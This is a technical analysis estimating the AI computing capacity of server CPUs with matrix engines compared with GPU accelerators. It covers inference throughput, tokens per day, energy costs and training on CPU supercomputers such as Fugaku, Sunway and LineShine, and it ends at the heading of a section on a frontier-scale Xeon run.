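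Two growth rates help update the stock estimate. DeLong (2026), in *Well, I Can Hammer the CPUs & the GPUs & the NPUs*, quotes Epoch's estimate that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. More recently, Epoch AI found that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The second rate covers only new chips, but the stock's growth rate should approach it over time. At these rates, the stock would grow from 15 million to between 30 and 37 million in the nine months to the end of September 2026.

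The table compares this with the middle estimate for AMX. The accelerator figures for 2023 and 2024 were calculated backwards from 15 million, assuming 3.3-fold growth a year. The CPU figures assume 40 cores per CPU and 95 percent of shipped CPUs in use in every year.

| End of | AMX Xeons shipped (millions) | AMX in use (millions of H100-equivalents) | AI accelerators (millions of H100-equivalents) | AMX relative to accelerators |
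|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 1.4 | 18% |
| 2024 | 7.7 | 0.75 | 4.5 | 17% |
| 2025 | 16.4 | 1.6 | 15 | 11% |
| September 2026 | 24.4 | 2.4 | 30 to 37 | 6.5 to 8% |

In 2024 the AMX total grew about as fast as the accelerator total because it started from almost nothing. In 2025 it roughly doubled, while the accelerator total more than tripled. Using the low and high values for every CPU input, the AMX total in September 2026 is between 2 and 17 percent of the accelerator total.

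Rising core counts have probably not stopped the decline. For the ratio to stay at its 2025 level, the Xeons that Intel shipped in the first nine months of 2026 would have needed an average of about 80 to 120 cores. The biggest Xeons have that many, but Intel also ships 16- and 32-core models, so the actual average is far lower.

Even so, Peddie reports that demand for CPUs exceeded supply in the third quarter of 2026, partly because of AI agents, which use ordinary programs and tools as well as a language model. Server CPU shipments were 23 percent higher than a year before. That is fast growth for a mature product, but much slower than the growth in accelerators, whose makers are selling more chips and also making each one much faster.

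Individual AI data centres now have computing power comparable to that of all the world's AMX Xeons combined. According to Epoch AI, the largest had 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, and the largest site's capacity has doubled every seven months. If that trend continued, the largest site had about 1.3 million H100-equivalents in September 2026, and two such sites would exceed the middle estimate for all AMX Xeons.

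### Server CPUs without AMX

AMD's EPYC processors have no matrix engine, but their vector units can also run AI models. AMD has shipped about 21 million server CPUs since the start of 2024. If these average 64 cores at 2.7 GHz, and every core performs 128 operations per cycle on 16-bit numbers, they add at most half a million H100-equivalents. The older EPYC 9004 series has narrower circuits and would be slower than this. The AMX totals exclude EPYC.

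Servers with SME, Arm's matrix extension, add very little to the total so far. Mercury Research puts Arm at a record 13.6 percent of server CPUs in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechRadar's *CPU shipments fall as consumers pay the cost for price rises*, though Mercury warns that its Arm estimates are less certain than those for x86. That share is about 1.2 million processors a quarter. But the main cloud designs have no SME, and neither does Nvidia's Grace, which is paired with many Nvidia GPUs and has the same core as Amazon's Graviton4. Semiconductor Engineering estimates that Nvidia shipped about 2.5 million Graces in 2025, more than twice its guess for all the cloud companies' own Arm processors combined.

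There is no public count of servers with SME, and the middle estimate is close to zero. In a generous upper case, one in ten of the Arm server CPUs from a full year would have SME and match an average AMX Xeon. They would add about 50,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2 percent of the AMX total.

Revenue figures greatly exaggerate Arm's importance because they include the price of GPUs in Arm servers. Arm servers took over 45 percent of server revenue, according to figures from the research firm IDC discussed in *Arm servers capture over 45% of data center market revenue* (Shilov, 2026). A server with Grace CPUs and Nvidia GPUs counts as an Arm server, so much of this revenue pays for accelerators that Epoch already counts.

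### Personal computers and phones

The AMX total covers servers only. Personal computers and phones are a separate quantity, with different owners and much less memory per device.

Intel says the "AI PCs" it has shipped can together perform about 4 zetta-operations (4 × 10²¹) per second, according to PC Gamer's *Intel says it's shipped slightly north of 100 million AI PCs*. If these are 8-bit operations, as is usual in such marketing, the total equals about 2 million H100-equivalents, nearly as much as the AMX Xeons. The figure does not cover CPU matrix engines, because an "AI PC" is a computer with a neural processing unit, a small accelerator separate from the CPU cores, and Intel's consumer processors do not have AMX.

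Apple's recent Macs have SME in their CPU cores. Mercury Research estimates that Arm processors made up 15.3 percent of the PC market in the second quarter of 2026. That share and Peddie's count of x86 chips imply about 11 million Arm PCs in the quarter. This total includes Chromebooks and other machines without SME, so the number of new Macs with SME must be lower.

Phones with SME could outnumber the server CPUs, but neither Arm nor the phone makers publish a count. The phones' total speed would also depend on the vector length each chip designer chose, so any figure in H100-equivalents would be a guess.

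### Who owns the capacity

Semiconductor Engineering estimates that the four largest cloud companies buy about half of all x86 data-centre CPUs. If the same is true of AMX Xeons, these companies have about 12 million, equivalent to 1.2 million H100s. Their share could be higher because they favour large processors, or lower because they buy many EPYCs and have begun to replace both Xeons and EPYCs with their own Arm chips.

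Anyone with an account can rent some of this capacity. Kechichian lists Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle among the companies that offer virtual machines on Xeon 6 processors with performance cores. None of the four discloses how many processors it uses for these services.

A smaller share of the AMX Xeons is in AI servers. Nvidia's eight-GPU machines typically have two CPUs, so the 4 million Hopper GPUs that Nvidia had shipped by October 2025 would need about a million CPUs. Not all of these are Xeons with AMX, so at most about 4 percent of the AMX Xeons work alongside Hopper GPUs. Counting them would add little to a data centre's total arithmetic, since two 56-core Xeons reach only about 4 percent of the peak of eight H100s.

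The other half of the Xeons is spread across a very large number of owners. According to Intel's annual report, server manufacturers sell its processors to multinational corporations, small and medium-sized businesses, telecommunications companies and governments, among others. Hardly any of these could assemble the CPU equivalent of a large AI data centre. A company with 1,000 dual-processor servers of the average type has about 200 H100-equivalents at peak, equivalent to 25 machines with eight H100s each.

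The only available figure for China is a rough proxy, its share of Intel's revenue, which was 24 percent in 2025 according to Medici List's summary of Intel's annual report. If China has the same share of AMX Xeons, it has 5.6 million of them, or about 580,000 H100-equivalents. The true number is probably lower, because the revenue covers all of Intel's products, including the PC chips that Chinese factories build into computers for export. If China has only 10 percent of the Xeons, the total is about 240,000 H100-equivalents.

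China's cloud companies were early buyers of Xeons with AMX. When Gelsinger spoke to investors in January 2024, Alibaba had already made fifth-generation Xeons generally available, while several other cloud companies were still preparing previews. Chinese-designed CPUs with matrix engines would add to the Xeon total, but no public shipment figures separate them from CPUs without matrix engines.

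## How much language-model inference that capacity could deliver

Memory, more than arithmetic, usually determines how fast a Xeon can run a language model. The roughly 23 million Xeons in use that have AMX, Intel's matrix engine, would produce far fewer tokens than their peak arithmetic speed would allow. If 30 percent of their time were spare, they could process about 55 trillion tokens a day with a 70-billion-parameter model, with a plausible range of 13 to 140 trillion. The highest published figure for China's AI use in June 2026 is more than 500 trillion tokens a day.

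### Prefill and decode

A language model first processes the whole prompt in parallel (prefill), then produces the answer one token at a time (decode). Both phases need about two operations per weight for every token, so a model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 billion operations per token.

The phases differ in how often the processor has to fetch the weights from memory. During prefill it can fetch a block of weights once and apply it to hundreds or thousands of tokens, so arithmetic sets the limit. During decode each token depends on the one before, so the processor has to read the weights again for every token. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, describe both cases with the roofline model:

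operations per second ≤ the smaller of peak arithmetic and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte read).

For a single answer, this gives a simple bound on decode:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights.

*Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) considers a CPU that performs about a trillion operations per second and reads 50 gigabytes per second from memory. Keeping its arithmetic units fully occupied takes 20 operations for each byte read. A 4-bit weight takes up half a byte and is used in two operations, or 4 per byte, so the arithmetic units are idle about four fifths of the time.

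A matrix engine adds little when a CPU is producing a single answer. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2025) found in *KTransformers* that the AMX matrix engine was faster than AVX-512, the ordinary vector instructions, for long prompts, but slower for producing a single answer.

### The bound for two Xeons and an H100

The largest open-weight models are mostly mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights. It uses about 17 billion of them for every token, and the other 654 billion are divided into blocks called "experts". For each token, the model uses 8 of the 256 experts in each expert layer. These add 20.4 billion weights across all layers, for a total of about 37 billion per token.

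The next table gives theoretical limits for one request with 8-bit weights. A server with two Xeon 6980Ps has about 1,690 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, and an H100 has 3,350. The prefill figures use the Xeon's base clock.

| Limit in tokens per second | Two Xeon 6980Ps | One H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 70B dense model, decode | 24 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-R1, decode | 45 | 90, but the model does not fit |
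| 70B dense model, prefill | 7,500 | 14,100 |
| DeepSeek-R1, prefill | 14,000 | 26,500, but the model does not fit |

DeepSeek-R1 needs 671 gigabytes for its weights alone. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, while the Xeon server can hold 1.5 terabytes. One CPU server can therefore replace a group of accelerators for a single user of a very large model, although it generates text more slowly.

Most servers have much less bandwidth than this one. Chen and colleagues measured 220 gigabytes per second on each of their 36-core Xeons, about a quarter of what a 6980P can reach. At the other extreme, *Striking the Right Balance between Compute and Copy* (2025) cites up to 7 terabytes per second for Microsoft's HBv5 cloud servers, twice as much as an H100, but HBv5 servers are specialised.

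### What batching changes

A server can handle several requests as a batch, reading each weight once and using it for all of them. Total output rises with batch size until something else becomes the limit. On paper, with 8-bit weights, both the 6980P server and the H100 need about 300 simultaneous requests before arithmetic becomes the bottleneck in decoding.

In practice, memory interferes earlier. For every request, the model keeps intermediate results for the text so far, known as the key-value cache, and reads them again for each new token. According to Patel and Singh, the cache of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model takes up 1.3 gigabytes for 4,000 tokens of text and 43 gigabytes for 128,000. With B requests, W gigabytes of weights and K gigabytes of cache per request, the bound becomes

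total tokens per second ≤ B × bandwidth ÷ (W + B × K).

An H100 that holds the 70B model in 8-bit form has room for only about seven requests of 4,000 tokens, which limits it to about 300 tokens per second. Operators avoid this limit by pooling GPUs. Eight H100s could serve 256 such requests at up to 17,000 tokens per second. Two Xeon 6980Ps have enough memory for the same batch but could produce at most 1,070 tokens per second, or about four per user.

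Batching helps less with mixture-of-experts models because different requests need different experts. If experts were chosen at random, eight requests would use 22 percent of DeepSeek-R1's experts and 32 requests would use 64 percent, so the server would read most of the model at every step. *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference through CPU-GPU Hybrid Design* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measured the gain from batching on a server with two AMD CPUs and two GPUs. Two requests together produced 1.56 times as many tokens as one, and six requests produced only 1.61 times as many.

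### Measured speeds on CPUs alone

The most useful test of the bound is in LMSYS's *Cost Effective Deployment of DeepSeek R1 with Intel® Xeon® 6 CPU* (2025), a blog post by Intel's PyTorch team about SGLang, a program for serving language models. Intel ran one request at a time on two 6980Ps, with 1,024 input tokens and 1,024 output tokens. DeepSeek-R1 with 8-bit weights took 68 milliseconds per output token, or 14.7 tokens per second, about a third of its bound. A dense 70B model took 76.5 milliseconds per output token, or 13.1 tokens per second, just over half of its bound.

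In the same test, Intel's code for the experts used 85 percent of the memory bandwidth. The whole program used a smaller share because the processors also have to run the attention layers, exchange results and wait for slower parts of the software. Speed depends on the choice of program too. With llama.cpp, a popular alternative, DeepSeek-R1 needed 172 milliseconds per token on the same server.

Prefill falls further short of its limit, reaching only 4 to 5 percent of the arithmetic peak at the base clock. The server took 2.6 seconds to process the prompt with the dense model and 1.9 seconds with DeepSeek-R1, or about 390 and 540 tokens per second. Individual AMX routines can do much better. Chen and colleagues sustained 21.3 trillion operations per second on a 36-core Xeon, 29 percent of its peak. PyTorch's standard AMX routine reached only 7 percent.

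Smaller models suit CPUs better. Lenovo Press (2026) reports results from MLPerf, an industry benchmark, for a server with two 86-core Xeon 6787Ps running Llama 3.1 8B. The server produced 776 tokens per second when it could process requests in any order, but only 282 when it had to respond quickly.

AMX gives Intel a moderate advantage over AMD in this kind of work. *Accelerating vLLM Inference*, by Buliya, Prabhakaran and Sun, reports a test by Intel in which two 64-core Xeons produced up to 40% more tokens than two 128-core EPYCs running the same 8B model. Each user had to receive a token at least every 100 milliseconds. In another set of runs, the largest advantage was only 7%.

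### Splitting a model between CPUs and a GPU

KTransformers, built by Chen and colleagues, runs models such as DeepSeek-V3, which has the same structure as R1, on two Xeons and a single GPU. The GPU holds the 17 billion weights that every token uses, and the server's main memory holds the experts. In each layer, the GPU runs attention and selects the experts. The CPUs then multiply the token's data by those experts' weights and send back a small result. Sending the weights to the GPU instead would be much slower, because the connection carries 32 gigabytes per second, while the CPUs can read 440 gigabytes per second from memory.

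The CPUs and the GPU often wait for each other. KTransformers reduces this waiting by adding the results of some experts one layer late, so that the CPUs can finish computing them while the GPU starts on the next layer. This made decoding up to 45 percent faster and lowered average accuracy by no more than 0.5 percent.

Long prompts remain a problem. Wang and colleagues report that KTransformers takes about 20 seconds to process an 8,000-token prompt with a 4-bit version of DeepSeek-V3, and they estimate about 100 seconds for 32,000 tokens. Their own system sends the weights to the GPU for prefill, which is worthwhile when thousands of tokens share each transfer, and processes 32,000 tokens within 30 seconds. It keeps the experts on two AMD EPYC CPUs for decode. These CPUs have no matrix engine, but the system still produces 21.5 tokens per second with DeepSeek-R1 at its original 8-bit precision.

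Adding GPUs helps mainly when many users send requests at once. In LMSYS's *Accelerating Hybrid Inference in SGLang with KTransformers CPU Kernels* (2025), going from one GPU to eight raised output by 26 percent for a single request and by 264 percent for eight simultaneous requests.

The table compares these results. For the hybrid systems, the bound counts only the experts that the CPUs read.

| Model and weights | Hardware | Requests at once | Output tokens per second | Share of bound | Source |
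|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B dense, 8-bit | 2 Xeon 6980P | 1 | 13.1 | 54% | LMSYS |
| DeepSeek-R1, 8-bit | 2 Xeon 6980P | 1 | 14.7 | 33% | LMSYS |
| DeepSeek-V3, 4-bit | 2 Xeon 8452Y, 1 GPU | 1 | About 16 | 37% | Wang and colleagues on KTransformers |
| DeepSeek-R1, 8-bit | 2 EPYC 9355, 2 GPUs | 1 | 21.5 | 36% | Wang and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1, 4-bit on the CPUs | Xeon 6454S, 8 GPUs | Up to 40 | 88 | Not comparable | LMSYS |
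| Llama 3.1 8B, format not stated | 2 Xeon 6787P | Many | 776 | Not comparable | Lenovo Press |

A realistic discount for decode is therefore about half of the theoretical bandwidth for dense models and a third for mixture-of-experts models. For prefill, 10 percent of peak arithmetic is a reasonable middle value, between the 4 to 5 percent that Intel's server achieved and the 29 percent of the best AMX routine. Better software could still raise these figures. *HiNa-MoE* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) ran some models up to 2.09 times as fast as earlier programs, partly by reducing traffic between the two CPUs in a server.

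### How much of the capacity is spare

Most server CPUs already have other work, and their owners rarely publish how busy they are. The closest figure is for China, where computing facilities nationwide ran at 71.4 percent of capacity, according to Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026). It does not separate CPUs from accelerators, so it is only a loose guide. The estimate below assumes that 30 percent of CPU time is spare, with a range of 10 to 50 percent.

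Even idle CPU time is not always usable. A model's weights occupy memory at all times, and other programs on the same server compete for memory bandwidth. An owner may also keep capacity free for busy hours.

AI agents are using up some of the spare capacity. Stokel-Walker (2026) describes the effect on the market in *Demand for data center CPUs has surged, and AI agents are responsible*. By July, the shortage was severe enough that suppliers were pushing Chinese cloud companies into long-term purchase commitments, according to *Server CPUs are AI boom's next scarce commodity* (Hsiao, 2026).

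### Tokens per day

An average server with two AMX Xeons has 80 cores at about 2.5 GHz and roughly 600 gigabytes per second of theoretical memory bandwidth. The table applies the discounts to such a server, assuming 8-bit weights, 32 simultaneous requests with 4,000 tokens of text each, and three prompt tokens for every output token. The last column assumes that the 23 million Xeons are all in two-processor servers and free 30 percent of the time.

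| Model | Memory for weights | Prompt tokens per second | Output tokens per second | Tokens per day, all spare capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B dense | 8 GB | 2,560 | 380 | 310 trillion |
| 70B dense | 70 GB | 290 | 86 | 55 trillion |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 GB | 550 | 15 | 16 trillion |

The two speeds assume a server that spends all its time either processing prompts or generating output. A server that does both might handle three prompt tokens for every output token. With the 70B model, the three prompt tokens take about 10 milliseconds and the output token about 12, so the server processes around 183 tokens per second, counting both kinds. The spare capacity equals about 3.5 million full-time servers, which could process about 55 trillion tokens a day (3.5 million × 183 × 86,400 seconds).

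The MLPerf result supports the table's figure of 380 output tokens per second for the 8B model. Scaled from 172 cores to 80, it comes to about 360 tokens per second.

The DeepSeek-R1 estimate is too high because many servers don't have 671 gigabytes of memory. If one in four servers has that much, the total drops to 4 trillion. A 4-bit version needs only about 404 gigabytes, according to Wang and colleagues, but it is less accurate.

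These speeds suit background work better than chat. In a batch of 32 requests, each user of the 70B model would get a token only every 370 milliseconds. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) uses 200 milliseconds per word, roughly reading speed, as its standard for acceptable service. Smaller batches would be faster for each user but would reduce total throughput.

The number of AMX Xeons could be anywhere from 13 to 31 million, and actual speeds could be from half to twice those in the table. Combining these uncertainties with the range for spare time gives 13 to 140 trillion tokens a day for the 70B model, if the errors are independent. The share of time that is spare matters most. If agents reduce it from 30 to 20 percent, the middle estimate falls from 55 to 36 trillion.

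These figures leave out AMD's EPYCs, which are nearly as numerous as the AMX Xeons and can decode well, as Wang and colleagues' results show. Including them might double the total, though they would process long prompts more slowly.

### Comparison with current AI use

Published counts of China's daily token use vary widely. TechNode's *China's daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) reports more than 500 trillion tokens a day as of June 2026, while Xinhua reported more than 140 trillion in August. CGTN's *China's token consumption to reach 100 quadrillion in 2026, says report* (2026) gives a forecast of 100 quadrillion tokens for the whole year, an average of 274 trillion a day. By the middle estimate, spare CPUs running a 70B model could therefore supply between a tenth and two fifths of China's use, depending on the count.

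Google processes nearly 32 billion tokens a minute for developers, or about 46 trillion a day, according to Rijo (2026) in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. That is slightly less than the middle estimate for the CPUs.

Token counts overstate how useful the CPUs are, because tokens from a 70B model cannot replace those from a much larger and more capable model. With DeepSeek-R1, which is closer in size to leading models, the spare Xeons could process at most 3 percent of the 500 trillion tokens, or less than 1 percent if only a quarter of the servers have enough memory. Agents also tend to use long prompts, which CPUs process slowly.

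### Energy and cost per token

Batching greatly reduces the energy used per token. In Lenovo Press' *Power-Efficient LLM Inference with Intel Xeon 6 Processors*, a 96-core Xeon 6972P running Llama 3.1 8B with 16-bit weights produced about 8 million output tokens per kilowatt-hour with 128 simultaneous users. With a single user, it produced nearly 30 tokens per second, which would be about 0.1 million tokens per kilowatt-hour if the server drew one kilowatt. Lenovo describes its results as system efficiency but also refers to processor power, so the figures may leave out some of the server's consumption.

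The average AMX server is older and less efficient. Assuming it draws one kilowatt, it would process about 660,000 prompt and output tokens per kilowatt-hour with the 70B model. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would cost about 15 cents per million tokens. Using all the spare capacity would take about 3.5 gigawatts, although the servers would draw some of that power anyway.

An H100 needs much less energy for the same output. At its rated 700 watts, it reads 4.8 gigabytes per second per watt, compared with 1.7 for the 6980P and 0.9 for the older 8480+. This makes the H100 roughly three to five times as energy-efficient for decode, where bandwidth limits speed.

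Using CPUs is cheaper than buying accelerators that would sit mostly idle. Wang and colleagues estimate that ordinary server memory costs about $3 per gigabyte and the high-bandwidth memory in accelerators about $30, so enough memory for DeepSeek-R1 costs about $2,000 in a CPU server and $20,000 in accelerators. Chrapek and colleagues found that Xeons with AMX can also be more cost-efficient than H100s for confidential inference, in which the hardware hides the data from the cloud provider.

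Chrapek and colleagues list a 32-core Xeon at $2,130, so two cost about 10 cents an hour when spread over five years. Including electricity, running the 70B model would cost about 30 cents per million tokens, not counting memory, the rest of the server or staff. An owner using spare time on existing servers would pay only for the extra electricity.

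## Training language models on CPU supercomputers

CPUs can run trained language models, but training one takes far more arithmetic and requires the processors to exchange results throughout. A few groups have trained models without GPUs. The best-documented language model among them is Fugaku-LLM, which a Japanese team trained on a CPU supercomputer and released in May 2024. It has 13 billion parameters (weights) and took about 3 × 10²² operations to train. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released two months later, took roughly 1,300 times as many.

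These totals come from a standard estimate:

training operations = 6 × parameters × tokens.

Two of the six operations are the same as in inference. The other four are for the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter.

### Fugaku-LLM

Fugaku is a supercomputer at the Japanese research institute RIKEN. It has 158,976 nodes, and each node has one A64FX, an Arm CPU that RIKEN developed with Fujitsu. Tokyo Tech, the university whose professor Rio Yokota led the project, says the team used 13,824 nodes and 380 billion tokens, about 60 percent of them Japanese. Most Japanese companies at the time continued the training of foreign open models, but this team started from scratch. The formula gives

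6 × 13 billion × 380 billion ≈ 2.96 × 10²² operations.

The training time depends on how much of the hardware's peak speed the team could use. *CORTEX* (2024), a study of brain simulation on Fugaku, puts the peak of an A64FX chip at 12.3 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so 13,824 of them reach 170 quadrillion. The run would take two days at that speed, about 20 days at 10 percent of it, and more than three months at 2 percent. The lowest rate is plausible, because an earlier project that trained a small cosmology model on 16,384 A64FX chips reached only about 2 percent of peak.

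Much of the project was software work. According to the team's announcement, reprinted in chiostocks' *Fujitsu & team debuts Fugaku-LLM* (2024), the researchers first moved Megatron-DeepSpeed, a program for training large models on many GPUs, to Fugaku. They then wrote a faster matrix multiplication library, combined three ways of dividing the training among nodes, and sped up communication over Fugaku's network.

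Fugaku-LLM was a respectable small model. It averaged 5.5 out of 10 on the Japanese version of MT-Bench, in which a stronger language model grades answers to open-ended questions, and scored highest in the humanities and social sciences, at 9.18. The Decoder reported that the team claimed the top result among open models developed in Japan, but there were few such models.

Fugaku-LLM used 8.7 percent of Fugaku. The Next Platform's *Japan Gets An LLM Compliments Of Fujitsu And RIKEN* (2024) suggests that the whole machine could therefore train a model with perhaps 150 billion parameters on 4.37 trillion tokens. This estimate multiplies both the parameters and the tokens by 11.5, the ratio of the node counts, so the number of operations rises 132-fold. Even with 11.5 times as many nodes, the run would take 11.5 times as long. If the original took 20 days, the larger one would occupy all of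 Fugaku for almost eight months.

### BaGuaLu and the Sunway machines

China's new Sunway supercomputer holds the record for model parameters on a machine without GPUs. *BaGuaLu* (Ma, He et al., 2022) describes a training system that ran on 96,000 of the machine's nodes, with more than 37 million cores. The researchers trained a model with 14.5 trillion parameters at just over 10¹⁸ operations per second (one exaflop) and showed that the system could handle 174 trillion parameters.

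Parameter counts like these are a poor measure of how much training a model received. BaGuaLu's models were mixtures of experts, in which adding experts increases the parameter count without a matching increase in arithmetic. The main requirement for adding parameters is memory. Training typically takes about 16 bytes per parameter, so 174 trillion parameters need about 2.8 petabytes. The 96,000 nodes had 96 gigabytes each, or about 9 petabytes in total.

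BaGuaLu demonstrated a training system but did not present a finished language model with benchmark scores. A parameter count and a peak speed are not enough to calculate total training compute, which also depends on how long the run lasts. At its one-exaflop speed, BaGuaLu could have done all the arithmetic used to train Fugaku-LLM in a little over eight hours.

Each Sunway processor can perform 55.3 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025). The peak for 96,000 of them is 5.3 exaflops, and BaGuaLu reached about 19 percent of that.

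Later publications about AI on the same machine have also covered methods or science. *SWattention* (2024) speeds up attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to the ones before it. The flame study used neural networks to replace slow parts of a physics simulation, and neither project produced a general language model.

### LineShine

In June 2026 LineShine, a new CPU-only machine in Shenzhen, took first place on the TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers. It was the first Chinese system to lead the list since 2017, according to TOP500. LineShine has about 45,000 LX2 processors, each with 304 Arm cores, and draws about 42 megawatts.

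Unlike the A64FX, the LX2 has a matrix engine. Its cores support SME, Arm's matrix extension. The published specifications imply 2,048 operations per core per clock cycle with 8-bit numbers, the same rate as AMX, Intel's matrix engine. With 16-bit numbers, the LX2 performs 512 per core per cycle, half the AMX rate. The whole machine has a peak 16-bit performance of about 11 exaflops, equivalent to about 11,000 H100s.

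*Transforming the Use of Earth Observation Data* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published training test on LineShine. The model has 6.3 billion parameters and reconstructs heavily compressed satellite images using what it has learned about the Earth's surface. Training ran at 1.54 exaflops on 40,960 processors, or 15.7 percent of peak.

It took a lot of tuning to cut the time for one training step with the 6-billion-parameter model on a single node from 51 seconds to 5. Moving the right data into the processor's small high-bandwidth memory halved the time, and new code for the vector and matrix units brought it down to under 8 seconds. The remaining reduction came from faster communication and a reworked version of PyTorch. PyTorch's overhead had been taking up about a quarter of the time, because its developers designed it mainly for GPUs.

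Data placement mattered because a core reads the nearest high-bandwidth memory at 450 gigabytes per second but reads memory attached to the other processor in its node at only 45. Each group of 38 cores has 4 gigabytes of the fast memory nearby. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept most of the training data in ordinary memory and reserved the fast memory for the calculations that gained most from it.

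The researchers measured the 1.54 exaflops in a run of about two minutes. They timed 20 steps of roughly six seconds each and averaged the last ten. They also report that the full machine needed 50 steps to reach a level of error that four nodes had not reached after 5,000. But the full machine processed 5,120 times as much data in each step, and so about 50 times as much in total.

LineShine could still train a sizeable language model if it sustained this speed. DeepSeek-V3, a leading open-weight model when it appeared in late 2024, uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take LineShine about 25 days at 1.54 exaflops. A mixture-of-experts model would probably run less efficiently than the satellite model, and a run of several weeks would also lose time to hardware failures.

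There is no sign so far that anyone has trained a language model on a CPU supercomputer. In *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026), Jack Dongarra, a founder of the TOP500 list, describes AI work on weather, drug discovery and materials, but no language model. He also counts 14 submissions based on LineShine for the Gordon Bell prizes in supercomputing. One project, *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), trained models that predict the forces between atoms, using LineShine and a second Chinese machine, which has accelerators.

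Per watt of chip power, Nvidia's A100 GPUs, which date from 2020, did about eight times as much training as the LX2s. Zhang and colleagues list MegaScale, a system that trained a language model with 175 billion parameters at 2.17 exaflops on 12,288 A100s. At their rated 400 watts each, those GPUs draw about 5 megawatts. The 40,960 LX2s, at 690 watts each, draw 28 megawatts and ran more slowly.

Part of the gap may come from the design of SME. Lockwood explains in *ISC'26 recap* (2026) that many threads on a GPU cooperate on one matrix multiplication, while each thread using SME fills its own small tile. He expects the SME design to help with small or oddly shaped matrices but to use more energy per operation, which would make it less suitable for the very large matrices in language models.

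### How general-purpose these processors are

Supercomputer designers call all three chips CPUs, but the chips differ a lot from each other and from the Xeons in ordinary servers. The table includes the Intel Xeon 6980P at its base clock for comparison. The last column shows total processing performance (TPP), the score that US export controls use.

| Processor | Machine | Cores | Matrix engine | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | TPP |
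|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A64FX | Fugaku | 48 | No | 12 | 1,024 | 197 |
| SW26010-Pro | New Sunway | 390 | No | 55 | 307 | 885 |
| LX2 | LineShine | 304 | Yes, SME | 241 | 4,000 | 7,680 |
| Xeon 6980P | Ordinary servers | 128 | Yes, AMX | 262 | 845 | 4,194 |

The A64FX has the strongest claim to being a general-purpose CPU. Matsuoka (2022) points out in *Towards FugakuNEXT* that it runs the same programs as a smartphone. Its 512-bit vector units are no wider than a Xeon's, and its TPP is far below every threshold in the export rules. It has fast stacked memory like an accelerator's, but only 32 gigabytes of it, so even a moderately sized model has to be spread over several nodes.

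Sunway's chip is closer to an accelerator. It has six groups of cores, each with one full-featured core that manages 64 simpler ones. The simpler cores do nearly all the arithmetic, and programmers usually have to write code to move data into those cores' small local memories. An ordinary program will run on the managing cores but leave most of the chip idle.

The LX2 is somewhere between a general-purpose CPU and an AI accelerator. Every core runs standard Arm instructions, and the machine uses Linux and PyTorch, but each core also has a matrix engine, and the chip has more memory bandwidth than an H100. Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* presents the matrix units as a way to run AI without GPUs and without moving data between two kinds of processor. The LX2's total processing performance (TPP), based on its 8-bit speed of 960 trillion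 operations per second, would put it in the upper tier of 3A090, the US export-control entry for advanced AI chips, if the entry covers CPUs. A Chinese chip in China needs no US export licence, so the TPP would matter mainly to a foreign factory asked to make the chip. Dongarra says the manufacturer has not been named.

Unlike the Xeons that thousands of companies own, all three processors were built for national supercomputer projects, each with its own network and a team of specialists to adapt the software.

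### What the interconnect contributes

In the simplest form of large-scale training, called data parallelism, every server has a copy of the model and processes a different part of the data. By the end of each step, each server has computed a gradient, a list of proposed changes with one number per parameter. The servers average their gradients, apply the result and start the next step with identical copies. With the usual method, each server sends and receives an amount of data about twice the size of the gradient.

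The gradient of a 13-billion-parameter model takes up 26 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers, so each server has to send about 52 gigabytes per step. The table shows how long this takes at each connection's full speed.

| Connection | Speed per server (GB/s) | Time to exchange gradients |
|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 200 | 0.3 seconds |
| Fugaku | 40.8 | 1.3 seconds |
| 25-gigabit Ethernet | 3.1 | 17 seconds |
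| 1-gigabit internet connection | 0.125 | 7 minutes |

If each server has two 6980Ps, runs at 15 percent of its peak and processes about 33,000 tokens per step, the arithmetic for each step takes 33 seconds. If the server can't compute and communicate at the same time, it is computing 99 percent of the time on LineShine's network, about two thirds of the time on the Ethernet connection and 7 percent of the time over the internet.

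Data parallelism alone doesn't work when the model is too big for one node. At 16 bytes per parameter, training a 13-billion-parameter model takes about 208 gigabytes of memory, more than six times what a Fugaku node has. Several nodes then have to share one copy of the model. If they split individual layers, they must exchange partial results within every layer, and each exchange holds up the next calculation, so delay matters as well as bandwidth. A message between two Fugaku nodes can arrive in as little as 0.49 microseconds, according to *Scaling Molecular Dynamics with ab initio Accuracy to 149 Nanoseconds per Day* (2024). Between continents, a message takes around a tenth of a second, about 200,000 times as long.

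Even supercomputers don't provide full speed between every pair of nodes. Lockwood infers from a diagram of LineShine's network that it has almost eight times less capacity at the top level than at the nodes. Zhang and colleagues arranged the training to fit this network. Four groups of cores on the same die share the work on one long sequence through common memory, sets of four nodes divide the optimizer's data among themselves, and the wider network carries mostly gradients. Someone with scattered servers would have to make similar choices with far less bandwidth and without knowing the network's layout.

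### A frontier-scale run on Xeons

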